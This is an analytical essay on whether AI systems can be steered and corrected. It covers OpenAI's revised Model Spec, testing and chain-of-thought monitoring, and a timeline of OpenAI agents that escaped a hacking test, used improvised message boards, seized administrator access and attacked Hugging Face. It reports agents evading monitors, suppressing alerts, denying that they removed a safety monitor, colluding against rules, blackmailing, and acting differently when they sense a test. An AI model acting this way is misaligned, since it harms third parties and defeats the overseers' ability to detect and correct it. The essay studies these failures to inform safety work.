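Feedback needs a standard, and OpenAI publishes its own in the Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave. OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the change was made because models now face situations that their instructions don't cover and need to use judgment there. The new version is organized around five values. The most basic is that the model should be faithful to what people intend. It should also avoid harm, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and take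 care over its work and the people it affects. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries for a model, developers who build products on the model direct it within those boundaries, and users direct its work within the limits that remain.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the old and new versions. The new one requires the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report any evidence that it is misaligned. It also tells the model not to get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action. The model should also treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did the opposite when it attacked a real company while writing that nothing around it was real. Mowshowitz thinks it odd that the simulation rule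 covers only side effects, since the direct effects are just as real.

A public standard lets outsiders distinguish a policy they dislike from a fault in the model. If an agent deletes a user's files and the Spec forbids it, OpenAI can't say the agent was working as designed. But a written rule has no effect until the model learns it in training. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

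Mowshowitz's main complaint is that in many of the new worked examples, several principles all support the same answer, so neither a reader nor a model learns what to do when principles conflict. A model could get every easy example right by following any of a dozen different rules, including some that OpenAI would hate, and those rules would give different answers only in the hard cases.

### Testing before release

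Testers give a model tasks in which it could misbehave, and count how often it does. One bad result proves that the model can fail in that way, but good results can only put a likely upper limit on how often it fails. If a model passes all of n independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tests is below about 3/n. Anthropic's first search of its records found serious misconduct in about one run in 23,000. To show with the same confidence that a new model does better, a company would need about 69,000 runs without serious misconduct.

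Even that calculation assumes that the tests are representative of the situations the model will face later, and models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, found that o3 and later models reasoned more about being tested as they went through training meant only to improve their capabilities. They also report that awareness of testing has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

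Testers can't assume that a model will behave the same way when it knows it is being tested, especially since Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far more often in runs where it had decided the situation was real. The experts consulted for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving give any meaningful evidence. They also disagreed about whether a model trained to be honest and open with its overseers would remain so outside training.

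Tests before release can also come too late. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that risks now emerge while a company is still developing a model. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Monitoring what models do and write

Monitoring takes place while an agent is working, so it doesn't depend on predicting how the agent will behave. The monitor is often a second AI model that can block an action or alert a person. It may see only the agent's actions, or its chain of thought as well. The experiments in *Monitoring Monitorability* show that monitors do better when they can read the chain of thought, and that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor.

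*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why a model's written reasoning should contain useful information. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. If a problem is long enough, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, using the text as working memory, much as a person uses paper for long division. So far people can usually understand what the model writes, but the design doesn't guarantee that they will.

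This protection is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that, in the institute's tests of unreleased models, it found evidence that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are declining. In the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some are declining faster than the institute had expected.

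A Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the most striking figures. The researchers set models mathematics problems and had them answer without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best that any earlier model could manage was problems worth about six minutes. (The minutes measure how hard the problems are and have nothing to do with how long the model took.)

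The argument about working memory still holds, but models can now do more without writing out their reasoning. Many decisions where it would be useful to monitor an agent's reasoning, such as whether to use a password it has found, take far less thought than a 40-minute maths problem.

Recent models are better than earlier ones at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models control their reasoning this way in ordinary use. In simulated tests, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to evade a monitor with access only to their actions. The monitor still caught nearly every escape attempt that required the most complicated actions.

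Test awareness appeared here too. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know a monitor is present.

According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind itself considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. However, the OpenAI agents that tried to alter their own records were open about it in their reasoning, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

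AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Finding nothing suspicious in what an agent writes is therefore less reassuring than it was a year ago, though a written plan to break a rule is as good a reason to stop the agent as ever.

### When models outgrow their overseers

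All four methods require somebody to recognize bad behavior, whether that is the person grading an answer, the author of a rule, the tester, or the monitor. The most serious argument that steering will fail is that bad behavior gets harder to recognize as AI improves. A manager who can't read code can't tell whether a programmer has fixed a fault or hidden it, and people may soon be in that position with most of the work they give to AI. The AISI report *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), which drew on those expert interviews, treats growing capability as the main problem, partly because it brings tasks that people find harder to check.

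They and their colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits, and identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. For example, developers could switch to designs that reason entirely in a hidden internal state, without writing anything down. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant. If they do, one of the best sources of evidence about what a model is doing will disappear, whether or not the model is deceptive. AISI adds that some losses could go unnoticed, because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

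The obvious remedy is to use AI to check AI, and having several checks helps most when they fail independently. If three independent checks each miss one serious failure in five, all three will miss the same failure only once in 125 cases. But if all three rely on the agent's written reasoning, and the agent has done the relevant thinking without writing it down, they may all miss the failure together, and the combined miss rate could be close to one in five. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore recommends using reasoning monitoring as one of several layers of defence, and warns that developers could easily lose this layer through their own choices.

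Feedback teaches a model to satisfy its graders, tests show how it behaves when it may know it is being tested, and the monitoring that might catch the difference is detecting less. This gives strong reason to expect misaligned systems to get past these checks, but weaker reason to expect steering to fail on the scale the argument requires, because many agents could cheat at their work without threatening human control in general.

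### The case that steering works well enough

The optimists' strongest evidence is how well models now understand what people mean. Much early writing about AI risk described machines that followed instructions too literally, with disastrous results, like Russell's superintelligence that gives everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A programmer then would have had to define "intention" to make a machine respect people's intentions, whereas OpenAI can write that its model should be faithful to them and the model has a good idea of what that involves. OpenAI is confident enough in this understanding that it has deleted most of its detailed rules about style.

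As Grace describes, developers also have commercial reasons to get steering right, since few customers would pay for an agent that empties their accounts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company responded when limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it turned the failures into new tests, improved the training, began monitoring whole runs, and gave users more control.

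Both sides can cite this case. The tests missed the problem, but the company found it in ordinary use and acted on it before many people were relying on the model. If most failures are like that, steering only has to improve faster than the failures get worse. Despite their warnings, AISI's researchers found in May that existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems.

Commercial pressure does less to correct faults that customers can't see. Somebody will notice if an agent deletes the wrong files, but a customer may not notice if it fakes a difficult analysis. AISI singles out AI safety research as an area where success is hard to verify and cheating would be especially dangerous. If companies use AI to work out how to align the next generation of AI, convincing fake results would make that generation harder to steer.

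A more basic reply is that a system can understand a value without holding it. A good con artist has to understand honesty well enough to know what an honest person would say next. Recent evidence supports this reply. AISI recorded cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway, and agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote that their actions were out of bounds. Better understanding would have made little difference in these cases.

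But understanding still helps. It removes the failures that come from misunderstanding, which were a large part of the original worry. Training a model to care about a concept it already has is also presumably easier than training it to care about one it lacks. The optimists have a good answer to the story about the tumours, but only a partial answer to the worry about an agent that knows the rule and breaks it.

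### How exact the aim has to be

Pessimists often argue that acceptable goals are such a small share of all the goals an AI could have that one chosen at random would almost certainly be unacceptable. Sceptics answer that developers don't choose goals at random. They observe how a model behaves, adjust its training and test it again, so they would quickly fix or discard a model that insulted every customer.

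Sceptics also think an AI can avoid causing a catastrophe without sharing all human values, which nobody knows how to list, let alone instil. It only has to care enough about people not to kill or permanently subjugate them. Billions of human beings meet this standard without having been designed to. An AI with a limited goal, such as making a reasonable number of paperclips by Friday, has little reason to take over the world. Limits on its time, spending and permitted actions may also make rebellion more trouble than it is worth.

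Specialists distinguish outer alignment, which is choosing the right goals and limits, from inner alignment, which is getting a trained system to adopt them. The sceptics' proposal mostly deals with outer alignment. The agents in OpenAI's hacking test had clear limits on what they could do, and many ignored them.

Trial and error also works only if developers can see the errors. Everyone notices when a model insults customers, but an agent that would seize power given a really good opportunity looks like any other agent until it gets one. How precisely developers must steer a system therefore matters less than whether graders, testers and monitors can tell if the steering has worked.

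The comparison with human beings isn't very reassuring either. People live among others of roughly equal strength, with laws and police, so their good behavior is poor evidence of what they would do with overwhelming power. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the weak argument's fourth premise, that the people in charge of AGI would be disastrous. Anyone who accepts that premise can't also offer ordinary human decency as proof that safe minds are easy to make. A sceptic who relies on that decency to dismiss the risk of losing control of AGI has a reason to worry less about the people who would control it, too.

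For an AI to cause doom, it must also be able to defeat everyone else. An AI that wants power but can't take it might kill people, but it wouldn't end the world. So developers only need to make AI safe enough before it becomes able to take power. Sceptics expect this to give them plenty of time, because a system can be brilliant at what it trained for and hopeless at other things, as the chess champion Bobby Fischer was when he believed absurd conspiracy theories. But companies want AI that can plan, persuade, write software, test computer security by breaking in, and run large organizations. Those skills are much more relevant to taking power than chess is, and Alexander's observation that models tend to improve at many things at once suggests that AI will gain them together.

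The two sides often seem to have different kinds of AI in mind. If a system relentlessly reshapes the world to suit its goals, a small omission from those goals could be fatal, because the system will sacrifice anything left out. A rough approximation is enough for a system that does limited jobs under supervision. How exact alignment has to be therefore depends on how relentlessly the AI pursues its goals and how much power it has. For an AI that could overpower everyone, it also depends on whether developers would have to succeed on the first try. On present evidence, approximate steering is good enough most of the time for the agents that companies sell today, but this is rather weak evidence about agents that people can no longer supervise.

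### Whose wishes, and which values

Suppose, though, that engineers succeed completely in making AI do what it should. This could mean that the AI does what its controllers want, or that it acts on values that are actually good. The two are the same only when the controllers are decent and wise.

OpenAI has mostly chosen the first. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI has a respectable reason, which is that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for an enormous number of people. The new Spec similarly warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a model that privately decides what somebody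 "really" wants is putting its own judgment in place of theirs.

Anthropic leans somewhat further than OpenAI towards instilling good values in its models. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue, and he thinks the two companies have moved further apart. He regrets that OpenAI dropped a section telling its model to love humanity, and that the company described the cut as removing guidance on style.

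The human-control branch of the weak argument needs the first kind of success, because a tyrant can rule through AI only if the AI does what the tyrant wants. An AI that acted on good values would refuse to find dissidents, and the tyrant would have to rely on human police, who sometimes refuse as well. In the formula, an AI that reliably refuses such orders lowers b, the chance that the controllers are disastrous, because they can no longer use AI to do the worst things they might do with it. It can do this without raising f, since refusing an order is not the same as taking power. If the AI overthrew the tyrant, however, that would be a loss of control, even if people were grateful for it.

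But somebody has to decide which values are good, and at present the developers do. If they are the utilitarians Hendrycks fears, who might trade humanity for a universe full of blissful AIs, an AI that shared their values would not protect anyone from them. Training an AI to share its developers' idea of goodness still steers it, indirectly, towards what they want. This avoids the human-control branch only if the values really are good and the AI keeps them when the people in charge would prefer that it didn't.

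OpenAI sets some limits that are meant to apply no matter who gives the orders. The red-line principles in its *Model Spec* (2025) begin by making human safety and human rights paramount, and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version leaves them unchanged. Users and outside developers can't override these principles, but OpenAI can, because it writes the Spec and trains the model. Anybody who took over the company could override them too.

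An AI with good values could resist its controllers only by refusing to let them retrain it. But developers want to prevent that behavior most of all, because nobody could fix the AI's values if they turned out to be bad. So the Spec requires the model to accept correction, which makes it safer if the engineers have made a mistake but more dangerous if the wrong people are correcting it.

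## How many chances there would be to correct a mistake

Training a model to accept correction helps only if somebody notices that it needs correcting and corrects it in time. The third premise of the weak argument, that a serious mistake will be hard to undo, determines both u, the formula's input for failures of steering, and v, its input for disastrous controllers. Almost all the evidence from the 2026 incidents is about u.

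### What a correction involves

To use a second chance, people have to complete five steps:

1. Notice the fault.
2. Accept what it means.
3. Agree on a response.
4. Still be able to carry out the response.
5. Finish before the next serious fault.

People can miss a fault because nobody is looking or because the AI system hides it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* compares a hostile AI to an American whose only aim is to make the Soviet Union more powerful than the United States. If he announces this in the town square, people will shun him, and if he bombs the nearest military base, he will probably do little damage and spend his life in prison. He does better to pass for a patriot until he can do real harm, so his neighbors see nothing wrong before then.

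People can also see a fault and explain it away. Anthropic did this at first with its models' break-ins, and didn't call the models reckless until September. Agreeing on a response is hard when it hurts one group and benefits another. A company that withdraws a faulty model loses customers to its rivals, and most of the people this protects are strangers to the company.

By the time people agree, they may no longer be able to act. The AI may control the computers they would need to stop it, or they may depend on it so much that switching it off would do more harm than leaving it on, for example if it schedules a country's deliveries of food and medicine. Finally, repairs may take too long. If engineers need three months to fix each serious fault, one at a time, and a new one appears every two months, unfixed faults pile up even though every repair succeeds.

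If each step has an 87% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, people complete all five about half the time, which gives the u of 0.5 in the middle case. At 95% per step, u falls to 0.23, and at 70% it rises to 0.83. These values may be too high, because dividing a correction into more steps makes failure look more likely, just as dividing a century into years did in Harms's example. Success at one step also helps with others. For example, an obvious disaster is hard to explain away and makes agreement easier.

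People may also get more than one warning. If each warning has a 20% chance of producing a lasting correction, five independent warnings have a 67% chance of producing at least one. But the warnings probably aren't independent, because a company that has explained away four of them is likely to explain away the fifth.

### The first try

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that the first attempt to align a system able to take over has to succeed. People can make mistakes with weaker systems and try again, but after a mistake with this one, no one would be left alive to do so. The book compares the problem to launching a space probe to Mars. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they can't retrieve the probe if something breaks on the way.

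Almost by definition, nobody gets a second attempt after a permanent takeover. The dispute is about how much people can learn beforehand. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the first critical attempt has to work. But he argues that researchers can learn from earlier failures by producing small examples of misalignment in the laboratory and testing remedies, as in other sciences.

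Christiano is more worried that nothing forces developers to finish this research. An airline won't buy a plane that can't stay in the air, so a manufacturer has to solve flight before it can sell anything. But an AI company can build useful products without solving alignment, and can continue this way until it has built AGI. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder for scientists.

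The events of 2026 fit his account fairly well. Anthropic's researchers learned a good deal from experiments on Mythos 5 that would have been impossible with a model too weak to hack anything. Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, when studying the models' alignment risks was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He says current models offer almost endless insight into what goes wrong. Meanwhile, companies have kept selling models that cheat.

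But lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to the first system able to take over. An agent with a poor chance of taking over has a reason to behave well, and that reason disappears when its chances improve. Developers may also not know when they have built a system that can take over, because that depends partly on how well everyone else has protected their computers. They could train and release it believing it was another practice attempt.

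### Sudden takeover and gradual loss

The claim that people must get AI right on the first try is most convincing if an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. For example, a system might be able to break into most of the world's important computers overnight and lock their owners out. The advantage is relative, so better defenses can remove it even if the AI doesn't change. If no system has such an advantage, takeover attempts will tend to fail, and people will still be able to respond.

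*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humanity could lose control without any takeover attempt. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI does more of this work, institutions have less reason to look after the people who used to do it. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies can ignore its citizens in a way that a government funded by income tax can't.

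Each transfer of work to AI can be sensible on its own, since a company that keeps slower and more expensive human staff may lose to competitors that replace them. The resulting losses of human control can also reinforce one another. Companies that AI has made rich can spend more on influencing laws, and the new laws can make it easier to replace people elsewhere. This can happen without any AI system wanting power or deceiving anybody. It belongs in the loss-of-control branch if nobody meant to hand over so much overall, even though people meant to hand over each task.

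In a sudden takeover, people notice the danger too late to act, or not at all. In a gradual loss of control, they almost certainly notice that machines are doing more of the work, but they disagree about whether this is a problem, and no particular day seems like the time to stop. There are many more chances to correct a gradual loss, and people can still vote while it is happening. But as they come to depend on AI, each chance becomes harder to use than the last.

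### Reasons to expect many chances

Most technologies have become safer through use, and driverless taxis are a recent example. Waymo began with employees behind the wheel and removed them one area at a time. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates* (Kusano et al., 2025), a study by Waymo employees, reports that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, the company's cars had about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would be expected to have. Regulators have also acted quickly when something went wrong. In October 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

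All five steps are relatively easy with cars. A crash is visible and kills few people, nobody doubts that it is bad, and an official can take the whole fleet off the road. Many AI failures are like this, which is a good reason to expect companies to fix them. But the 56.7 million miles are good evidence about the next million only because the cars don't behave differently when they have more to gain. People worry that a power-seeking agent would.

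Physical supply chains would also slow a takeover. AI runs on chips from a handful of factories, which depend on specialized machines, pure chemicals and steady electricity. An AI that seized every computer tomorrow would still need people to repair power lines, so people might have months or years to resist. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which AI quickly causes human extinction. It is a weaker objection to a takeover that leaves people alive, because an AI could pay or threaten the workers it needs, as human rulers do.

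In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how quickly people and organizations change will determine how quickly AI affects society, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense. A hospital that can work for a week without its computers is resilient, as is a bank that regularly checks that its backups work. Such measures make some would-be disasters survivable, and they don't require anyone to predict which AI system will fail.

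Their claim about pace is probably right for most economic effects, since companies have to reorganize before they benefit much from AI. It fits the July attack less well, because Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's experimental model to be harmed by it.

Governments can still switch some systems off, too. The US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). That is good evidence that people can carry out a response once they agree on one. But the model that led the attack on Hugging Face a month later was never on the market, so such an order would not have stopped it. Ronacher, who doubts that AI will cause extinction, says that people can turn off today's rogue systems once they find them. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic work on such a large scale that they can apparently fail to notice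 what their own systems are doing.

### OpenAI's incidents, step by step

The fullest test of these steps so far began in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The dates in the table up to July 25 come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The package store is the internal service the agents used to send messages and reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
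|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in the package store. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and some of the forbidden internet access. |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents in a hacking test and decide that the test can continue. |
| July 4–6 | The agents' activity makes the package store crash. OpenAI finds that they have administrator access, revokes it and blocks the flaws. |
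| July 7 | Hacking tests resume. |
| July 8 | Agents build a new message board and reach the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces the attack. OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is safe. |
| July 19–21 | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover its role, stop the test and inform the public. |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model that led the attack. |
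| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports. |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI. |

OpenAI's staff noticed several faults but missed the worst one. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned of its role in the Hugging Face breach almost by accident. While investigating a break-in on its own systems, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because somebody had used them in the attack. The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several clusters of machines. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the breach to find out it was responsible.

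Staff had more trouble accepting what the faults meant than noticing them. In June, they knew that agents were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but they let the test continue. In July, they found an administrator-level break-in and treated it as a flaw in the package store. They fixed the flaw but didn't address the agents' willingness to work together to get around the rules. The managers responsible for incident response still did not appreciate how important the message board was, and the agents had a new one the day after the tests resumed.

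The delay also affected the model. While the old board was open, OpenAI trained the agents that built the new one. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that in some training tasks, models received rewards after using methods of this kind. If OpenAI had taken the fault seriously in May, it might have had a different model in July.

Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it quickly agreed on a response. It blocked the hacking test on July 20 and delayed its next public model, Astra. But agreement was unusually easy in this case, because a single company was deciding what to do with a model it had never planned to sell.

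OpenAI was also able to act, and in a few hours its staff disabled 311 stores of messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Shutting down the model took longer. By July 23, staff had reported that every task using models from that family had stopped, but on July 29 they found another version still in use. OpenAI had less margin for error than this suggests, because the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool that an agent trying to avoid detection might have used.

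OpenAI had not finished by July 19, when another of its experimental models found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

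Many of OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during these tests. When OpenAI later tested models with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, they tried to compromise its systems less than a hundredth as often. But companies will still need to test dangerous models without those safeguards to measure what the models can do.

### Investigators and courts

Outsiders can sometimes correct a company that doesn't correct itself. But Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI chose the period their investigation would cover, July 7 to 13. This excluded the warnings in May and June and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The independent report therefore explains the agents' behavior much better than why OpenAI missed its earlier chances to stop them. To learn why, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI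 attack on Hugging Face* that this account omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents.

METR wants much more access for future investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, reproduce the behavior in similar situations, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changes. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wants investigators to have the same access and independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and would consider making this compulsory after the most serious incidents.

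That comparison is a good one. Flying became safe partly because airlines don't choose which hours of a flight the investigators may examine.

California is trying to force a correction by suing OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

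A court could order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, which would be a serious penalty. It could also impose civil fines of $2,500 per violation, but these might be minor. The fines would total $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, though it could count violations in other ways. The state sued four months after the attack, and a final ruling could take years, by which time the models in the case will be obsolete.

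### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. He gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. The second is the attack, which he thinks would have been a catastrophe if the agents had been equally misaligned but more capable. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants every leading AI company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

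Amodei proposes that companies admit permanent outside evaluators and that democratic countries together limit the pace of AI, then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. By that evening, according to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. The head of the chipmaker Nvidia had argued against slowing down two days earlier.

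In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and announced what Anthropic would do without one. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the main commitment. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and he calls it very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

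The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay to Anthropic's training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the training run can use whatever the researchers discover in that time, which makes up for most of the time lost.

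Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training each new leading model, it would not use that model for research into more capable AI. Lifland estimates that if this rule applied throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei recommends for a law, would delay it by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

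By these estimates, Amodei's measures fall well short of his own goal of an extra year or two, which he wrote in September could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026) harshly criticizes the gap in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had already compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour instead of stopping. After reading about the 14 days, he raised the slower speed in his comparison to 85 kilometers an hour.

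The forecasts model a process that nobody has seen, so the exact number of days means little. Still, the six-week delay would have to gain many times more time than estimated for the gain to matter much. The delay may do more to improve one model, because Anthropic will train it under a higher standard of alignment and security. According to a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If dangerous capabilities are six months away, three more days increase the time for safety work by less than 2%. Doubling the number of people doing that work could achieve far more.

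Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how much time people need. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years. Because that is much longer than America's lead over China, he thinks it would require an international agreement, and he wants companies to pause this research as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. If he is right, measures that gain weeks or months are useful mainly as practice for a much longer slowdown.

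### What the warnings have changed

The attack on Hugging Face was a warning shot, and people learned from it. OpenAI rebuilt much of its testing environment, other companies searched their own records, and the leaders of rival companies publicly agreed that they were moving too fast. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These responses show that it was too pessimistic to expect companies to ignore every warning.

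But they learned much more from the warning that became public than from the earlier ones. In May and June, the only people who knew about the agents' behavior had a test to finish, whereas the victim in July had its own records and no reason to keep quiet. This is a good argument for requiring companies to report serious incidents, as Amodei proposes, because the next dangerous fault may not harm anyone outside the company until it is too late to correct.

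In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one we get. The agents were easy to understand afterwards because they wrote down what they were doing and why. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which is one reason to take her warning seriously. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

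For failures like those of 2026, u is close to zero, because people found the agents and switched them off. The evidence for a low u is much weaker for agents that could hide or resist. The slowest steps were accepting what the faults meant and agreeing to make sacrifices to address them, and more capable AI doesn't automatically make people better at either. About four months passed between the attack and a six-week delay at one company. By the shorter of Amodei's estimates, a swarm might be able to take over the internet by March 2027, about two months after that delay is due to end.

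## Who would control AGI and what selects them

The fourth premise of the weak argument is that if steering works, the wrong people will control AGI. It determines b, the chance that the controllers are disastrous. Nobody knows yet who they will be, but the main candidates are the heads of the AI companies, their boards and investors, governments, security services, and insiders who seize control.

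One can accept the premise without thinking badly of anyone in particular, because ambitious people may be more likely to seek such posts, races may reward those who take risks, and holding power may change people for the worse. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others. How much they matter depends on what each candidate can decide.

### Formal power at OpenAI and Anthropic

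A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. The business is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. According to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026), Microsoft owns 27% of the business and the Foundation 26%, but only the Foundation appoints the board.

The Foundation's power to choose directors comes from a special share, separate from its 26% stake, so it could sell the whole stake and keep that power. Bracy (2026) worries about this in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. She belongs to a coalition of nonprofits that wants regulators to examine the arrangement. The Foundation also has sole authority over "safety and security decisions", but she says the company's articles never define that phrase. Not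 For Private Gain's *November update* adds that the Foundation has the sole right to appoint directors but not the sole right to dismiss them.

The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that unless the committee steps in, the decision belongs to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be overruling themselves. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. In September, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the committee. He had warned that nothing forces AI companies to solve alignment before they sell their products. Christiano can attend the company's board meetings but can't vote.

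Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, divides power differently. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed before the offering, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of the directors and whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a single share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, however many other shares the company issues.

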